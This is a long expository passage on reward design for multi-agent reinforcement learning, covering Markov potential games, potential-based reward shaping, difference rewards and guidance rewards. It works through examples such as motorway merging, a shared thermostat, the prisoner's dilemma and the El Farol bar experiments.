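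A conflict in a single state can also cancel out over the whole game. In another of their examples, two agents first play a contest in which one's gain is the other's loss, so the rewards in that state have no potential. At the next step, each receives what the other received in the contest, scaled up to cancel the discounting. If the contest is matching pennies and γ is 0.9, the winner gets 1 and then −1/0.9, while the loser gets −1 and then 1/0.9. Discounted to the time of the contest, both totals are 0. The agents then play an ordinary potential game, and after each round they return to the contest with a probability they cannot influence.

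Over the contest and the repayment together, each agent receives the sum of the two contest payoffs. This sum is the same for both, so it can be part of a common potential. Leonardos and colleagues obtain the potential for the whole game by adding this sum to the potential of the later state, weighting each term by how often the agents visit the corresponding state. The construction is artificial, since the second step repays whatever the first one took away. But it proves that checking the rewards state by state can lead to wrongly finding a common potential or wrongly ruling one out.

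Leonardos and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which makes a game a Markov potential game if the rewards in every state have a potential.

- The agents' actions do not affect which state comes next. Each agent then influences only the current reward, and the potentials of the individual states can be added up over time.
- The actions may affect the next state, but no agent can use its own policy to change the expected discounted total of its leftover terms d_i. This is trivially true if these terms are constant, as they are when all the agents receive the same reward.

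The two-state game breaks both conditions. A's leftover term is 2 in one state and 0 in the other, and A's choices affect how often the game visits each.

These conditions exclude some games in which the agents mostly want to cooperate. In one game, two agents want to make the same choice but disagree about which, and they keep playing as long as both pick action 0. Each agent's policy affects how long the game lasts, and so how many times that agent collects its leftover term. Leonardos and colleagues show that the usual way of building an exact potential fails here, though they state that the game still has an ordinal potential.

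### What happens when the agents learn

If each agent receives its own utility as its reward and adjusts its policy to raise its own return, it moves in the same direction as if it were trying to raise the potential. Designers therefore don't need to calculate the potential or send it to the agents. Together the agents climb one function, even though they are all learning at once and, as Garrido-Merchán notes, none of them can then treat the others as a fixed environment.

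Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents learning separately in a Markov potential game reach a point where no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. With exact gradients, the bound on the number of updates is proportional to 1/ε². If the agents estimate the gradients from samples of play, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. This approximate equilibrium may not be the best one. Different equilibria may give the agents different returns, and the agents may stop at one where the potential is far from its maximum.

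In their experiment, eight agents each chose one of four places to go. Agents earned more in more crowded places, and some places were better than others. If more than four agents went to the same place, the game moved to a bad state that greatly reduced every reward. To leave that state, they had to spread out until no place held more than two. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best places in the good state and to spread out two to a place in the bad one. The learning rate was about ten thousand times larger than the theorem allows, which suggests the theorem's limit is much stricter than necessary. At a rate ten times higher still, the agents did not converge reliably.

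Safety limits that depend on every agent's actions make learning harder. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that the policies with the highest potential within such limits are still a Nash equilibrium, as long as the agents consider only changes that respect the limits. But subtracting a penalty from the reward, the usual way to enforce a limit, can fail.

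In an example from Alatur and colleagues, two agents share a reward of 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 if they choose differently. They may both choose action 2 at most half the time. If they randomise independently, their best policy within this limit is for each to choose action 2 with a probability of about 0.71, which gives an average reward of about 3.09. Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a penalty, subtracted from the reward whenever both choose action 2. If the penalty is below 1, the agents do best by always choosing action 2, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, they do best by always choosing action 1, which gives a reward of only 3. At exactly 1 these two policies tie, so no penalty leads the agents to the best policy within the limit. Alatur and colleagues instead let the agents coordinate. Each agent works out its best improvement within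 the limits, and only the one with the most to gain changes its policy before they all try again.

### Approximate potentials

Most games have no exact potential, but a function may still come close to being one. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) measure how close. When one agent changes its policy, its return and the function may change by different amounts. The largest such difference, over all agents and policy changes, is the function's error, and α is the smallest error possible for any function in a broad class. They prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a function that achieves this minimum. If the agents' policies maximise that function, no agent can gain more than α by changing its own policy. Markov potential games are the case where α = 0.

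This guarantee is more useful when α is smaller. In matching pennies played once, the agents' gains around the loop add up to 8, while the changes in any function add up to 0, so at least one of the four steps must have a gap of 2 or more. A constant function has gaps of at most 2, so α is exactly 2. But no one can gain more than 2 by switching anyway, so the guarantee adds no information. If A's payoff for defecting alone in the prisoner's dilemma were 5.4 instead of 5, the gains around the loop would add up to 0.4. Spreading that total evenly over the four steps gives α = 0.1, which is small compared with the payoffs.

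Guo and colleagues derive upper limits on α for two practical kinds of game. When agents have almost the same reward, the limit grows as their rewards depart further from the common goal. In congestion games that last many steps, the limit grows with the number of states, the number of resources, and how strongly the use of resources affects the next state. It shrinks as the number of agents increases. They developed the approach partly because researchers lacked realistic games proven to have an exact Markov potential.

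### Merging onto a motorway

Driving is a natural candidate for a single signal, since drivers have their own destinations and preferred speeds but all want to avoid crashing. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) build each car's reward from terms that depend only on that car, such as how far it is from its desired speed, and terms that depend on a pair of cars and have the same value for both, such as a penalty for coming too close. Their proposed potential is the sum of all the individual terms and each pair's term, counted once.

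For a single step, P is an exact potential because when one car changes its action, the other cars' individual terms and the terms for pairs without that car stay the same. This also requires the two cars in a pair to give their common term the same weight. If one car counts a near miss twice as heavily as the other, a term that appears once in P cannot match both weights, although a weighted potential can solve this when there are only two cars.

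For decisions over many steps, Yan and Liu add the condition that a car's next position and speed depend only on its current ones and its own action. Their proof then assumes that when one car changes its policy, the other cars move as before. But they allow policies to depend on the state of the whole road, and the cars in their experiments observe the distance and relative speed of their neighbours. Suppose one car starts pulling in closer, and the car behind brakes. The second car's speed reward falls, which lowers the proposed potential, but this loss isn't part of the first car's reward, so the potential and the first car's reward change by different amounts. The proof therefore holds only if each car follows a fixed plan and doesn't react to the others.

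The driving results do not depend on the proof. Yan and Liu simulated a car joining a single lane from a ramp, with four cars ahead of it and four behind. All nine cars used one neural network, which the researchers trained to maximise the proposed potential. For comparison, they trained a policy for the merging car alone while the other cars followed a standard formula for human driving. They tested both policies in 500 simulated merges and averaged the results over five training runs.

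Neither policy caused a collision when the surrounding cars used the trained network or the standard formula. When those cars kept a constant speed regardless of traffic, the results were nearly the same, with an average of 15.4 collisions for the jointly trained policy and 15.6 for the policy trained alone. The jointly trained policy drove much more smoothly. Among cars that used the trained network, its average acceleration was 0.5 m/s², compared with 3.0 for the policy trained alone. It was also slower in all three kinds of traffic, averaging, for example, 5.7 m/s against 9.7 among cars that followed the standard formula.

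Yan and Liu also tested the policies in 100 merges based on recorded traffic from the I-80 motorway in the United States, which let them compare the policies with the recorded human drivers.

| Recorded traffic | Human driver | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 100 merges | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Average smallest distance to another car (m) | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 7.9 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
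| Average acceleration (m/s²) | 1.13 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (m/s³) | 2.63 | 4.07 | 0.73 |

The jointly trained policy kept the largest distance and drove most smoothly, while the human drivers were fastest. These results support training the cars together, but they don't show how much using a potential helped, because Yan and Liu did not test a policy trained on the plain sum of all the cars' rewards. That sum would count every near miss twice instead of once.

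## How does this problem differ from reward shaping?

Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training so that an agent learns faster. Suppose a robot gets its only reward at the far door of a building. It may need thousands of attempts to find the door, so a designer might add small rewards for getting closer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent trains on the original reward R plus an added term F, but the designer judges the result by R alone.

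Shaping therefore begins once somebody has chosen R. When agents want different outcomes, the difficulty is what R should be in the first place.

### Potential-based shaping

Carelessly chosen extra rewards can change what an agent learns to do. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a simpler version. Each move has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can collect reward forever by going back and forth.

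Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the shaping potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each place towards the goal, and there is no discounting, a move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3. Going to and fro costs 2, just as it did before the designer added anything.

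The same cancellation happens on every route. Over T steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

Σ γ^t · [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Each step adds γ^(t+1)·Φ(s_{t+1}) on arrival, and the next step subtracts exactly the same amount on departure. Only the first and last terms remain. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s_0). The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount:

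new return of π from s = old return of π from s − Φ(s).

The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and so do the gaps between their scores. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this is true even if the potential is a poor guide to the goal, though a misleading potential can slow the agent's learning.

A potential works much like an initial guess about how good each state is. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a simple Q-learning agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates are Φ(s). The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions only by comparing the estimates within a state. Experience eventually corrects a bad guess, but an agent with the wrong reward can still do the wrong thing even after learning perfectly.

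In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any transformation of the reward other than adding a potential term or applying a positive linear rescaling may lead to a suboptimal policy. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular environment, but no other form is safe in every environment.

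Tasks that end need one more condition. If an episode stops after N steps, the agent keeps the term γ^N·Φ(s_N), and its actions may determine which final state it reaches. A high potential at one of these states would then reward the agent for finishing there. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Gupta and colleagues derive the more general condition that the terms left over at the start and end of an episode must not, on average, depend on the agent's choice of action.

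### Why shaping cannot make A prefer B's temperature

In the room that A and B share, A's utility is 0 at 24 degrees and −36 at 18. Suppose B's unit is off, A chooses the temperature at each step, and A's reward for the step is its utility at the new temperature. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the room at 24 degrees gives A a return of 0, and holding it at 18 gives −36 × 10 = −360.

A designer who wants A to choose 18 degrees might give that temperature a potential of 40 and every other temperature a potential of 0. When A first cools the room from 20 to 18 degrees, it receives an extra 0.9 × 40 = 36, which offsets its discomfort on that step. But each further step at 18 degrees adds 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4. Discounted, those later losses add up to −36, so the extra rewards sum to zero and A's return is still −360. The extra rewards would cancel in the same way however large the potential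 was.

A plain bonus of 40 for every step at 18 degrees does make A cool the room, because A then receives 4 per step there and nothing at 24. However, the bonus gives A a new task that suits B instead of helping A learn its original task.

No potential can turn A's utility into B's. The designer would have to add the difference between the two utilities, which is +36 per step at 18 degrees and −36 per step at 24. Over the whole run, that adds 360 to one policy's return and subtracts 360 from the other's, while a potential adds the same total to both. For the same reason, shaping can't repair a badly chosen shared reward. If both units receive −(x − 21)², a good potential will help them reach 21 degrees sooner, but A and B will still disagree about whether they wanted that temperature.

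### Several agents learning at once

With several agents there is usually no single best policy to preserve, so the guarantee is about Nash equilibria instead. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the same cancellation as before means that shaping shifts the return of every policy an agent could choose by the same amount, so the agent's best replies do not change. If this is true for every agent, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating keeps that property, and no new equilibrium appears.

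Each agent can have its own potential, Φ_i. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the converse for this setting, that if an added reward between states does not have the potential form, it changes the equilibria of some game.

The equilibria stay the same, but the agents may learn a different one. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The safe route and both ways of matching are equilibria, but failing to match is not, because the first agent would do better on the safe route.

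Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the game 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match in 72% of cases |
| Potential that is highest where they match | To match in 100% of cases |
| Potential that is highest where they fail to match | To take the safe route |
| Bonuses without the potential form, largest for failing to match | To fail to match |

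The misleading potential kept the agents away from the best equilibrium, but it could not make failing to match worthwhile in the long run. The plain bonuses could, because they gave 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for failing to match. Failure was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, and matching only 10 + 10 = 20. The agents with the misleading potential also settled faster, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping.

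Where agents' interests conflict, the choice of equilibrium can decide who benefits. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each wants to cross first but would rather wait than crash. In one equilibrium the first driver always goes ahead, and in the other the second driver does. A shaping potential that encourages the first driver to approach the bridge early in training could teach the second to give way. The shaping would not change how either driver ranks its own policies, but the first driver would get the outcome it prefers. A designer who uses shaping in such a game therefore needs to check which equilibrium the agents reach.

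Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes and Littman in which an agent with reward shaping led an agent without it to a joint policy with a higher average reward. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Lasting cooperation can be an equilibrium of this game even without shaping, and shaping helped the agents find it.

### Adding the other agent's payoff

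In a prisoner's dilemma played once, shaping cannot produce cooperation. The game has one state before the agents choose and then ends, so the final potential is zero. Shaping therefore only subtracts Φ(s_0) from an agent's payoff in all four cases, and defecting is still better whatever the other agent does.

The incentives do change if the designer adds B's payoff to A's reward and A's payoff to B's.

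| A's action | B's action | A's own payoff | B's own payoff | Reward to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A now gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The agents now have a common payoff, and unlike in many common-payoff games, they have no trouble coordinating, because neither needs to guess what the other will do.

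The new reward makes A take account of its effect on B, which a game potential does not do. When B cooperates, A gives up 2 by cooperating, but B gains 3. When B defects, A gives up 1 by cooperating, and B gains 4.

The weight each agent gives to the other's payoff also matters. If A's reward is its own payoff plus w times B's, and B's reward is defined the same way, A does better to cooperate with a cooperator only if w is above 2/3, but does better to cooperate with a defector whenever w is above 1/4. With w = 1/2, for example, when B cooperates, A's reward is 4.5 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. When B defects, A's reward is 2.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. In the equilibria without randomness, one agent then cooperates and the other defects.

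If the designer wants the highest total payoff, the summed reward passes the goal test for both agents but fails the choice test, since each agent would defect if it cared only about its own payoff. The designer has changed what the agents are trying to achieve, and as a result each earns 3 instead of 1.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Some researchers would also count the summed reward as reward shaping, because they use the term loosely for any change to a reward that influences behaviour. *SAT-MARL* (2020), on training several agents to follow a specification, introduces shaping as an obvious way to influence what an agent does. Researchers also often classify difference rewards, which measure an agent's own contribution to a common goal, as shaping.

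Bahrpeyma uses "reward shaping" more narrowly, to mean adding a term to the original reward. Replacing the reward altogether, as developers do when they train a language model on a learned model of human preferences, is a separate category. So are redistributing the reward over time and guiding the agent without altering its reward. This classification helps show where the theorems about shaping might apply, but it isn't enough to tell whether an added term changes the agent's goal. For example, adding B's payoff to A's reward fits Bahrpeyma's definition, yet it reverses A's choice.

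What matters for conflicting interests is whether each agent still ranks its own policies in the same order. Let J_i be agent i's expected return before the change, K_i its expected return afterwards, and z the policies of all the other agents. The change preserves the agent's incentives if, for all z and for any two policies π and π′,

K_i(π, z) ≥ K_i(π′, z) exactly when J_i(π, z) ≥ J_i(π′, z).

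Potential-based shaping and doubling every reward both pass this test. The steady bonus for 18 degrees and the summed prisoner's dilemma fail it. Failing is not a problem if the designer means to change the agent's goal, but the designer then has to justify the new goal, including who gains and who loses by it. The original reward may still be wrong even when a change passes, because a change that preserves the ranking also preserves any mistake in it.

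Adding 10·a_B to A's reward doesn't change A's incentives in a game with a single step. If the game has many steps and B reacts to what A does, the same term can change them, because A may learn to provoke B into heating the room.

Small departures from the potential form can also matter. *SAT-MARL* computes its shaping rewards with a discount factor of 1, although most of its agents learn with a factor of 0.95. The difference between Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the correct term, 0.95·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is 0.05·Φ(s′). Each step therefore adds a bonus worth 5 per cent of the new state's potential, which later steps don't cancel. The researchers found that this made a negligible difference in their case, but the guarantee no longer applies, and such a bonus could change which of two nearly equal policies earns more reward.

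### Shaping rewards that change during training

Many current systems revise the extra reward as the agent learns. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states may fade, for example, or a program may improve its estimate of how close each state is to the goal. The original guarantee assumed a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, a paper from 2012, extended it to potentials that change over time, with the extra reward

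F_k(s, s′) = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

Here Φ_k is the potential when the agent leaves s, and Φ_{k+1} is the potential when it arrives at s′. The next step subtracts Φ_{k+1}(s′), so the terms still cancel. This shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria of a game with several agents.

Bahrpeyma's survey describes several ways real training systems can fall outside this result. Many programs store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both with the latest potential, each version of the reward is sound, but the agent learns from a series of different rewards, and the theorem does not establish that it will learn well. A potential may also depend on the agent's changing value estimates. The guarantee then applies to a larger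 problem in which those estimates are part of the state, and does not ensure that the original problem's best policies stay the same.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that any extra reward could be converted into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time without changing the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the conversion can change the best policy, as both Forbes and colleagues and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) report, so designers can't rely on it to add any incentive they like. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for dividing credit among cooperating agents, still cites the conversion as safe, although its own shaping reward is a difference of time-varying potentials over states.

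Behboudian and colleagues instead gradually reduce the extra reward to zero, so the agent finishes training on the original reward. Forbes and colleagues let the agent collect bonuses for exploring, then subtract their discounted total at the end of the episode. Their proof requires that each step's bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* corrects each bonus during training, using the agent's estimates of which actions are better under the original reward. Its guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy. These methods aim to keep a single agent's best policies the best, a weaker goal than preserving the order of all its policies.

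None of these guarantees ensures that an agent will find its best policy. Adding the same constant to every state's potential should not change how policies compare, but Müller and Kudenko found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it affected how well shaping worked with neural networks.

### Confusing means with ends

A reward can also be wrong when only one person's interests are involved. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook more vegetables, when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

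In reinforcement learning, this is a confusion between a state's reward and its value, which includes the rewards the state is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy reward that mixes the two,

(1 − β)·r + β·V*,

where r is the true reward, V* is the value under the best policy, and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion. They show that even a small β can have severe results in an environment with three states. The agent usually waits a long time in the first state, which pays nothing. It then reaches an intermediate state, which costs 1 per step, and from there it can move on to a final state that pays a large reward M and sends it back to the start.

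Suppose M is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round gets a reward of 99 every 1,002 steps, or about 0.1 per step. Now let the proxy give 5 in the intermediate state, because that state leads to something good. Staying there forever gives 5 per step by the proxy, while going round averages only about 0.1, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, this happens once M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

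The mistake can arise when developers learn a reward from people's choices. People often choose a state because of what it will lead to, but a common method assumes they react only to the rewards in the short sequence they see. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps in this forward-looking way, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

The same value function would have worked very well as a shaping potential. Klassen notes that setting Φ = V* makes the best achievable return zero from every state, which would make learning easy. With V* as the potential, the agent gains credit when it reaches the intermediate state and loses that credit when it leaves, and with no discounting it earns nothing extra by staying. If V* is used as the reward instead, the agent receives it again for every step it stays.

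In the room example, a designer would make this mistake by rewarding A's program for running its heater. If B's unit were also heating at full power, A's program would keep heating and the room would reach 28 degrees, which neither A nor B wants. Rewarding A's program for A's actual comfort corrects that error but does not resolve the conflict with B.

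## Should agents with one common goal all receive the same reward?

A designer who builds a team of robots or programs can often avoid conflicts of interest, because there is one goal, G, the agents have no comfort of their own to protect, and the designer writes every reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) contrasts this with economics, where a regulator can only add incentives to the preferences people already have.

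When agents share one goal, the goal test matters most, and the obvious choice is to give every agent G itself as its reward. This reward always passes, because it rises exactly when G does. But agents can take a very long time to learn from it, and they can learn much faster from other rewards that also pass.

### What a team score leaves out

Suppose three robots work in a warehouse, and G is the number of parcels they deliver in an hour. Robots 1 and 2 could deliver six each. Robot 3 delivers nothing and blocks an aisle, so each of the others delivers one parcel fewer. G is therefore 10, but would have been 12 without robot 3.

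| Robot | Team score | Score without this robot | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 10 | −2 |

The shared reward gives robot 3 as much as the robots that did the work. The difference reward, which is the team score minus the score without that robot, gives it −2.

Learning programs compare the rewards that follow different actions, so robot 3 could still learn not to block the aisle if it always got 10 for blocking and 12 for parking in a corner. But the shared reward also varies with the other robots' results. If robot 1 has a flat battery in the hour when robot 3 tries parking, the team delivers only 6 parcels, and robot 3 receives 6 for parking after receiving 10 for blocking. With difference rewards, it gets 0 for parking whatever the others do, and less than 0 for blocking whenever at least one of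 them is working. The shared reward also favours parking on average, but robot 3 needs many more hours to learn this.

### Factored rewards

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if every agent's reward passes the goal test. To see that difference rewards achieve this, let z again be the actions of all the agents except i, and let c_i be a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. For a single step, the difference reward is

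D_i(a_i, z) = G(a_i, z) − G(c_i, z).

If agent i switches from a_i to a_i′ while the others keep their actions, the last term stays the same, so

D_i(a_i′, z) − D_i(a_i, z) = G(a_i′, z) − G(a_i, z).

The difference reward therefore rises exactly when G rises, and by the same amount, so it is factored. This proof works for any default. Tumer and Agogino (2002) point out in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* that it also works if the designer subtracts any other quantity that agent i cannot affect. According to Wolpert and Tumer in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a reward is factored if and only if it increases with G and otherwise depends only on things the agent cannot affect.

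G is thus an exact potential for agents that maximise their difference rewards. As in other potential games, the agents may settle on an equilibrium that is not the best one. Suppose two robots score 10 if they meet at the front door, 5 at the back and 0 if they miss each other. Once both go to the back, neither gains by switching alone, whether they receive a shared reward or difference rewards.

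Difference rewards are not shares of the total. In the warehouse they add up to 8, although the team delivered 10 parcels. If lifting a crate is worth 1 and takes two robots, each of them has a difference reward of 1. If either could have lifted it alone, each gets 0, because the crate would have gone up without it. This would be a strange way to divide wages, but it gives each robot the right information about whether its presence matters. (Clarke payments in economics use a similar subtraction for people who have interests of their own.)

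The proof requires that agent i cannot affect the subtracted term, which is harder to ensure when agents react to one another. Suppose agent 1 names a number, agent 2 copies it, and G is the number agent 2 writes down. If the designer replaces only agent 1's action with a default and leaves agent 2's as it was, G does not change, so agent 1's difference reward is 0 whatever number it names. Wolpert and colleagues therefore replace everything that agent 1's action influenced, including what agent 2 wrote. The designer can calculate this reward from the formula for G, what happened, and which parts of what happened agent 1 affected, without simulating how events would have gone if agent 1 had been absent.

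### Learnability

All factored rewards agree about which of an agent's actions are better, but they differ in how clearly the agent can see this. Wolpert and colleagues measure that clarity by what they call learnability. For a single step it is

λ_i = ‖∇_{a_i} r_i‖ / ‖∇_z r_i‖,

the sensitivity of agent i's reward to its own action, divided by its sensitivity to everybody else's.

Suppose G is the sum of 100 agents' outputs. G's sensitivity to an agent's own output is 1, and its combined sensitivity to the other 99 outputs is √99, or about 9.9, so its learnability is about 0.1. An agent's difference reward is its own output minus a constant. This reward doesn't depend on the other agents' outputs, so its learnability is infinite.

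If each agent produces either 0 or 1 and the others choose at random, the others' total has a standard deviation of about 5, while the agent's own choice changes G by only 1. The agent would have to try each option about 200 times before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error, whereas with the difference reward it needs to try each option only once.

Such a clean separation is rare. Tumer and Agogino report that a reward generally can't be both factored and completely independent of the other agents. In the warehouse, for example, the harm robot 3 does by blocking the aisle depends on how many other robots need to pass.

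The default affects learnability but not whether the reward is factored. Under some approximations, it is best to subtract the average value of G over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. This is hard to do exactly because a new reward changes the agent's behaviour and therefore those probabilities. Designers can instead use a fixed default close to the agent's average action.

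### The bar experiments

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar when it is neither empty nor overcrowded. Each week, 168 programs each picked one of seven nights to attend. A night with x guests was worth x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at about 2.2 with six guests, and G was the total for the week. Six guests on every night would add up to only 42, so there were four times as many programs as the bar could ideally hold.

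Each program estimated every night's reward from its own past visits and usually chose nights with higher estimates. The researchers compared three rewards with the same learning settings.

| Reward to each agent | Total value in a typical week after 2,000 weeks | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward: the week's total minus the total without this agent | 13.05 | Less than about 220 weeks |
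| Shared reward: the week's total | 6.01 | 6,500 weeks |
| Equal split: the value of the night, divided by its number of guests | 3.25 | The total fell over time |

With difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights, and the other 132 came on the seventh. This is the best possible arrangement, because overcrowding one night keeps the other six pleasant. With the equal split, the agents spread out evenly and overcrowded every night.

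The payments in an equal split add up to G, so a change that raises everyone's payment must also raise G. But an agent can raise its own payment at the others' expense, even when this lowers G. Suppose one of the 132 agents on the crowded night moves to a night with six guests. Its equal share rises from almost nothing to 0.31, but the value of that night falls by about 0.03, because seven guests are slightly too many. Its difference reward would be almost 0 on the crowded night and −0.03 on the other, so with that reward it would stay.

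If the guests were people who wanted to enjoy themselves, many would object to the best arrangement. If each night's enjoyment were split equally among its guests, 36 of them would get 0.37 each and the other 132 practically none. With 24 guests every night, everyone would get about 0.02. The difference reward passes the goal test but fails the choice test. That failure is acceptable for programs but would need some justification for people.

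Wolpert and colleagues studied team size in a version where only one night counted. After 2,000 weeks, the shared reward worked well for small groups but got worse as the number of agents grew, while the difference reward was hardly affected. The equal split did badly at every size. With 168 agents, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks to converge, five times as long as the difference reward. The difference reward also needs less communication, because an agent can calculate it from the attendance on its own night.

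The second study, by Wolpert and Tumer, compared difference rewards calculated with three defaults: staying at home, coming every night, and an average action that spread the agent's visits evenly over the week. Sixty agents each attended between one and six nights a week, depending on the version, and the results were averaged over 20 runs. The average action did well, and better than the shared reward, in every version. Staying at home did slightly worse when agents had to attend many nights. Coming every night did badly when agents attended few nights but caught up at six, where it was close to what they actually did.

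### When agents cannot plan well enough

Factored rewards rank an agent's actions by how good they are for the team, but an agent with limited foresight may still choose badly. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) therefore separates two uses of a reward. The objective reward measures how well the team has done, and a guidance reward is what each agent tries to maximise when it plans. The best guidance rewards lead to the highest objective reward, given how these particular agents plan.

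They tested this with two agents that could not communicate. Before each move, an agent simulated a limited number of possible futures to a limited depth, predicting its partner's moves from how often the partner had made them before. In the Food-Shelter task, food appeared at the end of one of five corridors, and the agents scored 1 whenever they gathered it. The shelter broke down with a probability of 0.3 at every step, and the team lost points until an agent repaired it. Ideally, one agent would collect food while the other stayed at the shelter.

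The guidance reward was the objective reward plus a multiple of a number that was higher in places the agent had not visited recently. A positive multiple encouraged the agent to explore, and a negative one encouraged it to stay in familiar places. The agents kept adjusting this multiple in whichever direction seemed to raise the objective reward. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of team, running each setting in Food-Shelter 100 times for 5,000 steps.

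| Guidance reward | Result in Food-Shelter | Result in Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns its own | Best | Second |
| Both agents learn the same one | Second, by a small margin | Best |
| Both use the objective reward | Far behind | Worst |

These rankings held at every limit on computing time, even though learning a reward left less time for planning. In Food-Shelter, one agent typically learned a small positive multiple and went looking for food, while the other learned a small negative one and stayed near the shelter. The researchers also tested adding an action for staying still, which is useless for finding food. Food-gathering agents with their own learned rewards used it 185 times, compared with 1,113 times for those with the objective reward. With another planning setting, the figures were 140 and 683.

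Individual rewards are not always better, even for limited agents. In Pursuit, two agents had to trap a moving prey in a corner. They did not need different roles, and a single learned reward was easier to find than two. In Food-Shelter, individual rewards helped agents divide up the work, but this advantage disappeared when the agents could plan to the greatest depth tested. Agents with the objective reward then specialised at least as well.

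A guidance reward of this kind can fail the goal test. An agent with a bonus for exploring may prefer an unfamiliar corridor to a more useful place. Because the bonus lacks the potential-based form used in reward shaping, it can change which policy earns the most reward. The team still did better with the bonus because it partly made up for the agents' limited foresight. The goal test suits agents that maximise their reward well, but for weaker agents, designers also have to check how they behave when given the reward.

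### Two rewards inside one animal or program

Parts of a single system can also need different rewards. A young songbird has to learn both how to move its muscles to produce a good song and when to practise instead of looking for food. Suppose one signal trains both skills and rises with the quality of the song. The bird's muscle control improves, but while it still sings badly, it gets little reward for practising and may give up when it needs practice most. If the signal instead rises when the song is bad, the bird keeps practising but learns the wrong movements.

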